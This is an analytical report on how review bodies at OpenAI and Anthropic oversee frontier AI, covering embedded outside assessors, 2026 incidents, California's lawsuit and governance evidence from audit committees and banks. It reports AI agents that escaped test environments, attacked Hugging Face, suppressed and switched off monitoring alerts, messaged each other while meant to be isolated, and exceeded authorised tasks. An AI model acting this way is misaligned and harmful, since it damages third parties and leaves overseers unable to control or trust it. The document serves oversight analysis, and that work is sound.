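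The company replied to the letter on October 9, but it is unclear whether the SSC has answered it. Unlike outsiders, the committee could ask for the investigation's records and speak to both sides. If its members relied on management's summary, they would be judging the dismissals based on an account from the people who ordered them.

Senate Bill 53 may not protect employees in Korbak's position. It forbids retaliation for reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to address the problem, but it does not list outside assessors. Employees who speak to an assessor therefore depend mostly on the company's own rules, and the researchers' request for clear rules makes sense whichever account of the dismissals is right.

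### Outside testing before November 2026

OpenAI had used outside testers for years, but largely to check its own claims. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their role as confirming or adding evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) show that testers received early versions of its o3 model as well as launch candidates. OpenAI reported the testers' findings "where possible and relevant."

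The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar approach, in which developers engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. The developer then controls assessors' evidence as much as management controls a briefing. That evidence can still be valuable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers.

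OpenAI could also control what the testers published. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it could question a version without the usual safeguards and read the model's raw reasoning. But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post, as METR disclosed at the top.

On September 12, 2026, just after Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, Sam Altman pledged to give them much broader access at OpenAI, which would be ongoing and "employee-like". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication.

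The four areas were safety cases, critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious incidents of misaligned behaviour. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that the principles include claims agreed in advance and access within legal, security and intellectual-property limits. These are ordinary terms for a contractor, but an employee can find problems that nobody thought to include in a contract.

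### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the agreements on November 16. The four organisations have different tasks:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether tests can provoke this, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
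- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, in which the model learned from rewards for its results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still needs an agreed scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means gaming a test's scoring.
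- Goodfire will study models' inner workings to help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

Transluce may return for about eight weeks in early 2027, when it would also learn how test results affect release decisions. That could be the most useful part of the programme for a board committee, because it would show whether warnings reach the people who approve a launch.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, assessors can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

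OpenAI also selects which employees Apollo can speak with, although Apollo may suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who wanted to tell Apollo about a hidden test would therefore have to let the company know first, and few would probably try after the October dismissals.

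Even when a conversation is approved, Apollo cannot publish an employee's claim on their word alone. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff switched off a monitoring system for a week. Before publishing this, Apollo must establish it independently, for instance from the system's logs, or ask OpenAI for a formal attestation, a statement confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to Apollo's terms as quoted by thezvi.

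Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but Apollo can explain how the removals affect those conclusions. Transluce will report to both OpenAI and the public, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, though thezvi notes that it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work for OpenAI and cites a press report that Goodfire had turned down a takeover by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion.

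### Objections and OpenAI's answer

Critics do not think this matches the access employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots."

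thezvi reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode called METR's scope extremely narrow but considered the collaborations a reasonable first step. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. thezvi's own objection, which is more important for a safety committee, is that none of the four assessments is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor could therefore find every test sound without discovering that management had skipped a required review.

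Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why the auditors had to, given Altman's public promise. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo thinks a truly independent assessment needs employee-level access and regards the pilot as a first step towards broader rights.

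OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. OpenAI's answer is a fair explanation for the detailed procedures, since any company opening its training records to outsiders has to work out how to protect them. It is a less convincing explanation for the missing Slack access and the approved list, because Anthropic had announced a much more open arrangement a month earlier.

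### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* also reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers published. Anthropic became more open as negotiations went on.

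| Terms | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Four agreed claims about models working against their developers | Risks, incidents and the company's practices |
| Staff | Employees selected by OpenAI | Employees encouraged to share information as they would with a colleague |
| Off limits | Information that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
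| Publication | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and claims based on interviews need proof or its attestation | No veto, and METR can publicly dispute redactions |

The restriction on model architecture, meaning the model's basic design, is a gap because a design change could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, which was one of the dismissed researchers' concerns at OpenAI. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks, since these assessors may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. METR's team is also separated from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

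Most assessors at Anthropic will have less freedom than METR. The company plans three tiers of access, and assessors in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of the August 2026 Risk Report, is in that tier. Assessors in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is so far the only assessor in the highest tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

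Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but conceded the parallel was imperfect. One difference is scale. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

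The other difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. Anthropic chose METR, although its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers of its Risk Reports. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it probably doesn't need any one developer's money. But it still relies on developers for access, and a developer could decline to invite it back after a harsh report.

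METR has nevertheless published unwelcome findings about both companies. In March 2026 it found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents, and in October METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found several in OpenAI's. Each investigation took three weeks and gave the company information it could use to fix the problem. A finding that management had ignored its own safety staff would be a harder test of these arrangements.

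### Evidence that bypasses management

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to giving directors evidence unfiltered by management. Its staff can follow a problem across the company, hear from employees who are not on an approved list, and publish a conclusion that executives dislike. The main weakness is that METR's reviews of two parts of the August Risk Report came out on October 20 and November 5, too late to influence the decisions the report covered. Directors could learn more, and sooner, by questioning the METR team while it is on site.

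OpenAI's agreements would give the SSC much less information if its members saw only the published reports. Companies say redactions protect trade secrets and security, but directors already have a duty to keep the company's secrets, so assessors could send the committee a full version before publication. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) shows that something similar is practical even with outsiders. For an earlier review of the same Anthropic report, METR had read a draft of an internal review and five passages that the company redacted from the public version, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions.

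The White House Accord calls for an outside auditor to report to a board committee, but management could still choose the auditor and the questions. The SSC would have more independent evidence if it made those choices itself and heard the results before deciding on a release. The private staff interviews that METR proposed in October would also help. An engineer who didn't trust the hotline could tell the assessor about the fifth test, and the committee could ask management for the result without learning her name.

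## What the review bodies did in disputes and incidents

A review body's rules describe what it may do, but disputes and accidents are better evidence of whether anyone consults it when time is short and stopping is expensive. OpenAI has the longest record of such cases, and its two best-known early ones involved bodies with a lot of formal power. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 without the approval of the safety board it shared with OpenAI. In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both had serious accidents and paused some of their work, but it is much harder to tell what their review bodies did in response.

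### A test the joint safety board had not approved

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a joint deployment safety board to review powerful new models before their public release. In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that he had heard the test used an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

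Microsoft at first denied that the test used GPT-4. It later confirmed that some results came from an early version of the model and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

In *The Optimist*, a 2025 book about Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey writes that nobody told OpenAI's nonprofit board about the missed review, and that one director heard about it from an employee in a hallway after a meeting. According to Hagey, Altman had also told the directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

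In 2026, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the joint board during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. She did not think the model had been very dangerous, but she wanted the company to get used to following its safety procedures before it had models for which a mistake would matter more.

The joint board could only review tests that someone submitted to it. Microsoft's staff may have thought a small test in one country did not count as a release, or they may have known it did and gone ahead anyway. It is still not public who decided to go ahead, who sat on the joint board at the time, or whether anyone faced consequences.

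### Altman's dismissal and return

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit voted to dismiss Altman, accusing him of not being consistently candid with them. The four were Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The board controlled the whole business, so no investor could outvote it. Altman returned five days later, and several of the directors who had opposed him left the board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025).

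Between Altman's dismissal and his reinstatement, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever also signed it and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many of the employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Investors also pressed the board to bring Altman back.

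The former directors say the dispute was about whether they could believe what Altman told them. In a 2024 interview on the podcast *The TED AI Show*, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In her deposition for the Musk case, she described OpenAI's original mission as "deeply related" to safety, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*.

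Two of Altman's senior colleagues supported parts of this account under oath. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever testified he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth.

Opponents of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman thought they had mishandled a personal dispute. In their letter, employees questioned the board's competence to oversee the company, and the board had given staff very little explanation. OpenAI's new directors then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to a summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The firm attributed the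 dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

When asked in court in May 2026 whether he was trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so" and conceded that there had probably been times in his life when he had not told the truth, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Musk had accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose, so the outcome does not settle whether the directors were right in 2023.

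The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The directors could have had a safety reason for acting without having a particular dangerous product in mind. If Toner is right about the inaccurate information, the board could not have known whether OpenAI's products were safe. WilmerHale's finding of a breakdown in trust is as consistent with that explanation as with a personality clash.

The board gave in because most of the people who built the models were about to leave, not because anyone had legally overruled it. If they had gone to Microsoft, they would have continued the same research without the nonprofit's oversight, so keeping Altman out could have defeated the purpose of dismissing him. Employees can force any review body to back down if they oppose its decision strongly enough and another company will hire them.

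The threat to resign would probably work less well against a smaller decision. Hardly anyone would resign over a three-week launch delay, especially if the reviewers explained it. The 2023 board could take the most drastic step, dismissing the chief executive, but had no established way to stop a single model. The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt releases has since filled that gap. D'Angelo, the only director who voted for the dismissal and kept his seat, is one of the committee's five members.

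### Before the attack on Hugging Face

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems. Staff had several chances to stop the cybersecurity evaluation in which the attack began, according to Not For Private Gain.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
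| May | Agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages | Work continued, because nobody understood the significance |
| June 27 | Suspicious activity came from the evaluation | Responders advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| July 4 | The agents had crashed an internal server | Staff repaired it, and the evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Nothing about the attack, which was under way | No response |
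| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack several days later |

Incident responders and research staff are the people on record as making these decisions. OpenAI has not said whether anyone took the June or July decisions to senior management. The coalition Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC had any part in those decisions, or whether its members knew that agents had previously escaped from test environments. In September it was still asking OpenAI to disclose both.

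The committee's documented role began after the attack, when OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee the company's investigation. That is a reasonable job for it, but the investigation covers decisions the committee might have been able to prevent. If its members knew about the earlier escapes and did nothing, they would be overseeing an investigation into their own conduct.

The contract that gives the SSC an approval right over safety and security decisions is still secret, so it is unclear whether the SSC had to approve the evaluation. Even a generous reading of the contract would be unlikely to require five part-time members to approve every test. A duty to report would be more practical. Biosafety committees do not watch every experiment either, but their institutions must report serious spills to NIH immediately. A similar rule at OpenAI could have required staff to tell the SSC within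 a day about any agent that left its test environment. The responders on June 27 would then have had to explain to someone outside the research organisation why they were letting the evaluation continue.

A reporting rule works only if staff detect the problem. OpenAI has acknowledged that its software for monitoring its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident." If a director had asked in early July whether the monitors had raised any alarms, the truthful answer could have been no, which would have sounded reassuring.

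Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and calls OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to put the mission first on safety. The coalition opposed OpenAI's restructuring, and warnings always look clearer after an accident. But the decision to resume the evaluations on July 7 is hard to defend as bad luck, because the agents had already crashed a server by then. One OpenAI employee acknowledged that "related incidents have been happening for a while."

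### The August pauses and the release of GPT-6 Astra

While investigating the attack, OpenAI was also finishing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the higher of the two thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On August 18 it announced that it had also paused some reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, classified Astra as Critical on September 1, and began releasing it to selected organisations two days later.

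Not For Private Gain points out that when OpenAI classified Astra, it had not yet added the promised safeguards for Critical models to the framework. OpenAI instead described precautions for Astra, including isolated testing environments, extra monitoring and stronger protection against theft. The coalition calls these precautions improvised.

Rules written in advance would have given the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the SSC a standard to hold management to. Instead, they had to judge precautions that OpenAI designed while preparing to launch Astra. Those precautions may still have been good. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities and made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests.

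The public account of the decision to release Astra describes only what "OpenAI" did, so outsiders cannot tell whether the SAG recommended the release, whether the SSC asked for changes, or whether management proposed the two-week pause. The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Zico Kolter's testimony about two formal requests for delay. He testified on May 12, before the attack on Hugging Face, so neither request can have concerned the attack or the decisions that followed it.

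Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board on September 9, six days after the release began, which also limits what he can have contributed.

Not For Private Gain mentions reports that Astra uses a new technique that makes it more capable and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If these rumours are true, OpenAI's developers would have adopted the technique long before the launch. The SSC's clearest power is to halt a release, but by that stage the company would have had to rebuild much of the model to remove the technique. The committee would have needed to hear about it during development, when its authority is less certain.

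A pause can also affect a committee member's personal finances. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, cites documents from the Musk case showing that D'Angelo, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, own shares in Cerebras, which makes AI chips. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after its 2025 agreement with California. A long halt to training could reduce OpenAI's need for computing power, so D'Angelo may have a financial interest in avoiding one. He might recuse himself from such decisions, but OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

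### GPT-6.1 Astra and the September pause

The clearest case of safety tests stopping a release came later in September. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorised tasks. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the release.

The reports attribute the decision only to the company. Management may have read the test results and stopped the release on its own, the SAG may have persuaded management to stop it, or the SSC may have rejected it or made clear that it would. The first would show that managers can act responsibly without a committee, while the last would be the strongest evidence so far that the SSC can stop a valuable product. OpenAI wants credit for both its caution and its oversight, so it has a good reason to disclose which happened, and it could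 do so without revealing anything about the model.

A few days earlier, OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any other runs in which they used tools. The Greek technology outlet Infocom, relaying a TechCrunch report, links the pause to a series of incidents. In one, an agent in a training task gained access to a public chatbot service, causing users' images to leak. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites.

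OpenAI said at the time that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. How much that condition constrained OpenAI depends on who had to be confident. If the SSC had to agree, it controlled when training restarted. If management could decide alone, the pause was voluntary throughout, and management could have ended it for commercial reasons without breaking any promise.

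It is unclear whether the pause has ended, or when. According to Infocom, Altman and Brockman wrote about it in the past tense in a later post. TechCrunch asked OpenAI whether it was still in force. The post describes the pause as a sacrifice OpenAI made without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards. That sacrifice is a reason to think the pause was real, since a company gains little from stopping its best models for show, but it does not show who could have extended the pause.

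Altman and Brockman also proposed requiring companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time their models pass an agreed level of capability. They suggested concentrating, for the first level, on whether people can still monitor the models, which OpenAI has found harder as models improve. Their post leaves open who would enforce the standards. OpenAI's SSC could already ask for this proof, because it can require safeguards even for a model that meets the company's own thresholds.

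They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. TechCrunch noted that OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. A committee without technical staff could not check them either, and would have to accept management's word that a model had not yet reached the level at which management must provide proof.

### Anthropic's incidents and Google's

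On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Not For Private Gain attributes these incidents, and a similar one at Meta, to companies accidentally leaving models in environments that were not sealed off. It describes OpenAI's incident as the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

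Other cases reached the public through journalists. Four advocacy groups list some of them in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. They allege that AI agents acting without human control submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall around Georgia's vote-count data. The press reports they cite attribute both incidents to Anthropic's models. The allegations overlap with Not For Private Gain's criticisms partly because the same lawyer, Tyler Whitmer, worked on both documents.

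At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Its remaining promises to delay development depend on how it compares with its competitors, and none appears to have required these steps. The company therefore seems to have done more than its policy demanded, but it also had an obvious practical reason to stop tests that had just gone wrong.

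Anthropic announced these measures as a company. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop models, so that officer probably took part in the decision to pause some of the training. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have raised the incidents at their regular briefings, but it is not public whether they did or how soon Anthropic told them. The board gets quarterly updates on suspected breaches of the scaling policy, but a badly configured test might not count as a breach. In that case, a director could learn about a break-in from the news before any scheduled report.

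Later in the year Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, so this delay came earlier in a model's development than any of OpenAI's decisions to hold back a release. Review bodies rarely get to make this kind of decision, because the company has no finished model to show them at that stage. According to Infocom, Anthropic told TechCrunch that it had made the decision independently of any safety incidents.

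That statement rules out the most obvious explanation but doesn't identify who wanted the delay. The RSO or Amodei could have ordered it under the policy, and the board could have asked for it. The trustees had no vote but could have argued for it. If Anthropic published the reason in its next Risk Report, readers could at least tell whether the delay depended on a condition, such as finishing a new safeguard, or lasted for a fixed period.

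Google also had an incident while testing Gemini. Its current Frontier Safety Framework would not help an outsider find out who was responsible for the response. Google's descriptions of the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) and the Launch Review forum do not clearly cover an accident during a test either. At OpenAI, critics can ask whether the SSC knew, because the 2025 agreement makes that committee responsible for safety and security practices. Google has no equivalent body that they could ask.

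### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. No court has ruled on any of the complaint's allegations.

Bonta's central claim about oversight is that the attack on Hugging Face was predictable. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment with exploitable flaws and "without proper oversight." He also alleges that the company:

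- removed safeguards from its models during experiments while assuring the public that it kept these experiments under strict control;
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped;
- broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak;
- learned about the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The allegation about internal policies matters most for the review bodies. If Bonta can show that those policies required a SAG review or a report to the SSC, and that staff skipped it, the case would resemble the test in India. If the policies allowed the responders to decide alone, the fault would be in how OpenAI designed its oversight.

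In the complaint's opening paragraphs, Bonta blames a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, and mentions neither the SSC nor the 2025 agreement. He sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He did not claim breach of contract, perhaps for tactical reasons. The agreement contains no penalties, while a company can break the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public, whatever its committees did.

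Bonta has nevertheless sued the OpenAI Foundation as well as the business. The Foundation's board appoints the SSC, so the state is seeking to hold the overseer responsible along with the company. A year earlier, he had said in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that OpenAI's concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized." The lawsuit shows that he no longer considers those concessions sufficient, though it does not prove that the agreement failed.

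The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has revealed. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The larger figure comes from OpenAI's own reports and does not mean that there were 80 separate cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK points out. Some of the undisclosed cases may have been trivial, but that would not fully explain the gap, because OpenAI had promised in September to favour openness about such incidents "even when significance is uncertain."

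The state alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The 2025 agreement already gives the attorney general's office quarterly access to senior people at OpenAI. If the state's account is accurate, those meetings did not give the office the information it needed about the incidents. The SSC could have the same problem because its members also depend heavily on company briefings, although they have stronger grounds than an outside official to demand the full records.

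One allegation concerns the monitoring systems that any reviewer would rely on. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If agents can do that, a committee cannot treat a lack of alerts as evidence that nothing went wrong. It would need someone to test the monitors, which is part of what METR has agreed to do at OpenAI once the two settle the scope.

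In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that all the large developers have found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support his point that the problem is not unique to OpenAI. But they do not rebut the allegation that OpenAI's staff saw warning signs and carried on, and his statement does not address whether the SSC knew about those signs.

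Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to test its models safely and to give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by the business and one by the Foundation, the total would be only $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements to individual users. An order restricting how OpenAI tests and trains its models would probably cost it far more than the fines.

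The lawsuit could also reveal what the committee knew. Kolter's account of the two delays came out in the Musk case, and the state could now ask for the SSC's minutes and briefing papers from May to July. The Federal Trade Commission is seeking some of the same facts. On October 14 it demanded documents about safety incidents and safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. If Anthropic's documents include its briefings to the trustees, they could show whether the Trust heard about the three break-ins before the public did.

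## Evidence from other industries on whether independence changes decisions

Outsiders know too little about the disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic to tell whether more independent reviewers would have decided differently. Other industries have much longer records. Researchers have compared the audit committees of hundreds of companies, scored the risk officers of large American banks, and surveyed the boards that approve research on people. Companies with stronger or more independent reviewers do better in several of these studies, but careful companies may be more likely to choose such reviewers. When US rules made other companies appoint them, researchers found little sign of improvement.

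### Audit committees and manipulated earnings

An audit committee is a group of directors that oversees a company's accounts. Like a safety committee, it judges evidence from managers who want a favourable answer. *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management* (Klein, 2002) found that companies with more independent audit committees had smaller abnormal accruals, a common sign of manipulated earnings.

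Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash its operations bring in. For example, a company may record a sale before the customer pays, and managers have to guess how many customers never will. Researchers estimate normal accruals from a company's sales growth, its property and equipment, and the pattern in its industry. If the estimate is minus 5% of assets and the company reports minus 2%, abnormal accruals are 3% of assets. Some of that may be honest judgement, so the measure is only a rough guide to cheating.

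Klein's (2000) working paper of the same title covered 687 large US companies in the early 1990s. Abnormal accruals were smaller where outsiders held a majority of committee seats, by about a third on one version of the measure. Committees made up entirely of outsiders did no better than the rest.

The result is less certain than it looks. About 87% of the companies had a majority of outsiders, so the comparison depends on the 90 or so that didn't. In tests that didn't control for other variables, the effect also disappeared when Klein moved the cutoff from 50% to 40% or 60%. She concluded that the threshold was a majority, which makes sense if committees vote, but a result that depends on one cutoff could also be partly due to chance.

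Companies also choose their committees, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of independence. Klein (2002), in *Economic determinants of audit committee independence*, found less independent committees at companies with strong growth prospects or repeated losses. A company that keeps losing money has a reason to flatter its accounts, whoever sits on the committee. Klein adjusted for past losses and company size, but no study can adjust for differences in how honest chief executives are.

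A better test became possible in 1999, when the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require audit committees of at least three directors, all independent. Among 1,122 companies, Kim and Klein (2017), in *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes on Audit Committee*, compared those that already complied with those that had to change. They found no gain in share prices or in the quality of financial reports.

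This does not contradict Klein's earlier finding, because the exchanges had already required or encouraged a majority of outsiders on audit committees. For most companies, the 1999 rule therefore showed only the effect of going from a majority of outsiders to all outsiders. Review groups inside AI companies consist mostly of employees, so a first outside majority could make more difference there than the 1999 rule made to audit committees.

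### Scoring a bank's risk officer

A bank's chief risk officer tries to stop traders and executives from taking gambles that usually pay off but occasionally cause enormous losses. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied whether banks did better when this officer had more standing. The 72 banks in the study held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

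The researchers scored each bank every year on six items, four about the officer and two about the board committee that oversees risk. To apply the scoring to Tarn, the invented AI developer, suppose its chief safety officer is not on the executive team and its chief executive earns $10 million a year. The officer is not among the five highest-paid executives, so her pay is not public. In such cases the researchers took the pay of the fifth-highest earner, here $2 million without stock, divided it by the chief executive's pay, and subtracted one percentage point. Tarn then promotes her and pays her $4 million without stock.

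| Item | Before the promotion | After |
|---|---|---|
| The company has such an officer | Yes | Yes |
| The officer is an executive | No | Yes |
| The officer is among the five highest paid | No | Yes |
| Officer's pay without stock, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 19% | 40% |
| An independent director on the committee has worked in the industry | No | No |
| The committee meets more often than the average one | No | No |

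The average ratio at the banks was 31%, so the promotion takes Tarn's officer from well below average to well above it. The researchers combined the six items using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix that best captures the differences between banks. Because the weights come from the data, calculating Tarn's overall score would require the same six facts about many other developers, and only a dozen or so developers exist.

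The index measures an officer's rank and pay as signs of influence. It does not record who can dismiss her or whether she can stop a launch, and its pay ratio excludes her stock. A co-founder with billions of dollars in shares, like the known holders of Anthropic's scaling-officer post, could score well on rank and still have a strong financial interest in releasing the model.

The researchers measured a bank's risk by its "tail risk," the average share-price loss on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, about a dozen days. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the financial crisis had about 11% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 5% to 13% less tail risk, depending on the method.

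The more direct evidence about decisions is inconclusive. Banks with higher scores seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities during the crisis, which would suggest that their risk officers had restrained the traders. But the effect became too weak to support that conclusion once the researchers accounted for the very largest banks' disproportionate holdings of these securities.

A cautious bank may both promote its risk officer and avoid gambles, without the officer causing the caution. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk controls in later years, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. To test whether the controls themselves reduced risk, they compared each bank with itself over time. They also predicted each bank's risk-control score from changes at other banks of similar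 size. Stronger controls were still associated with lower risk, though they acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to tell apart.

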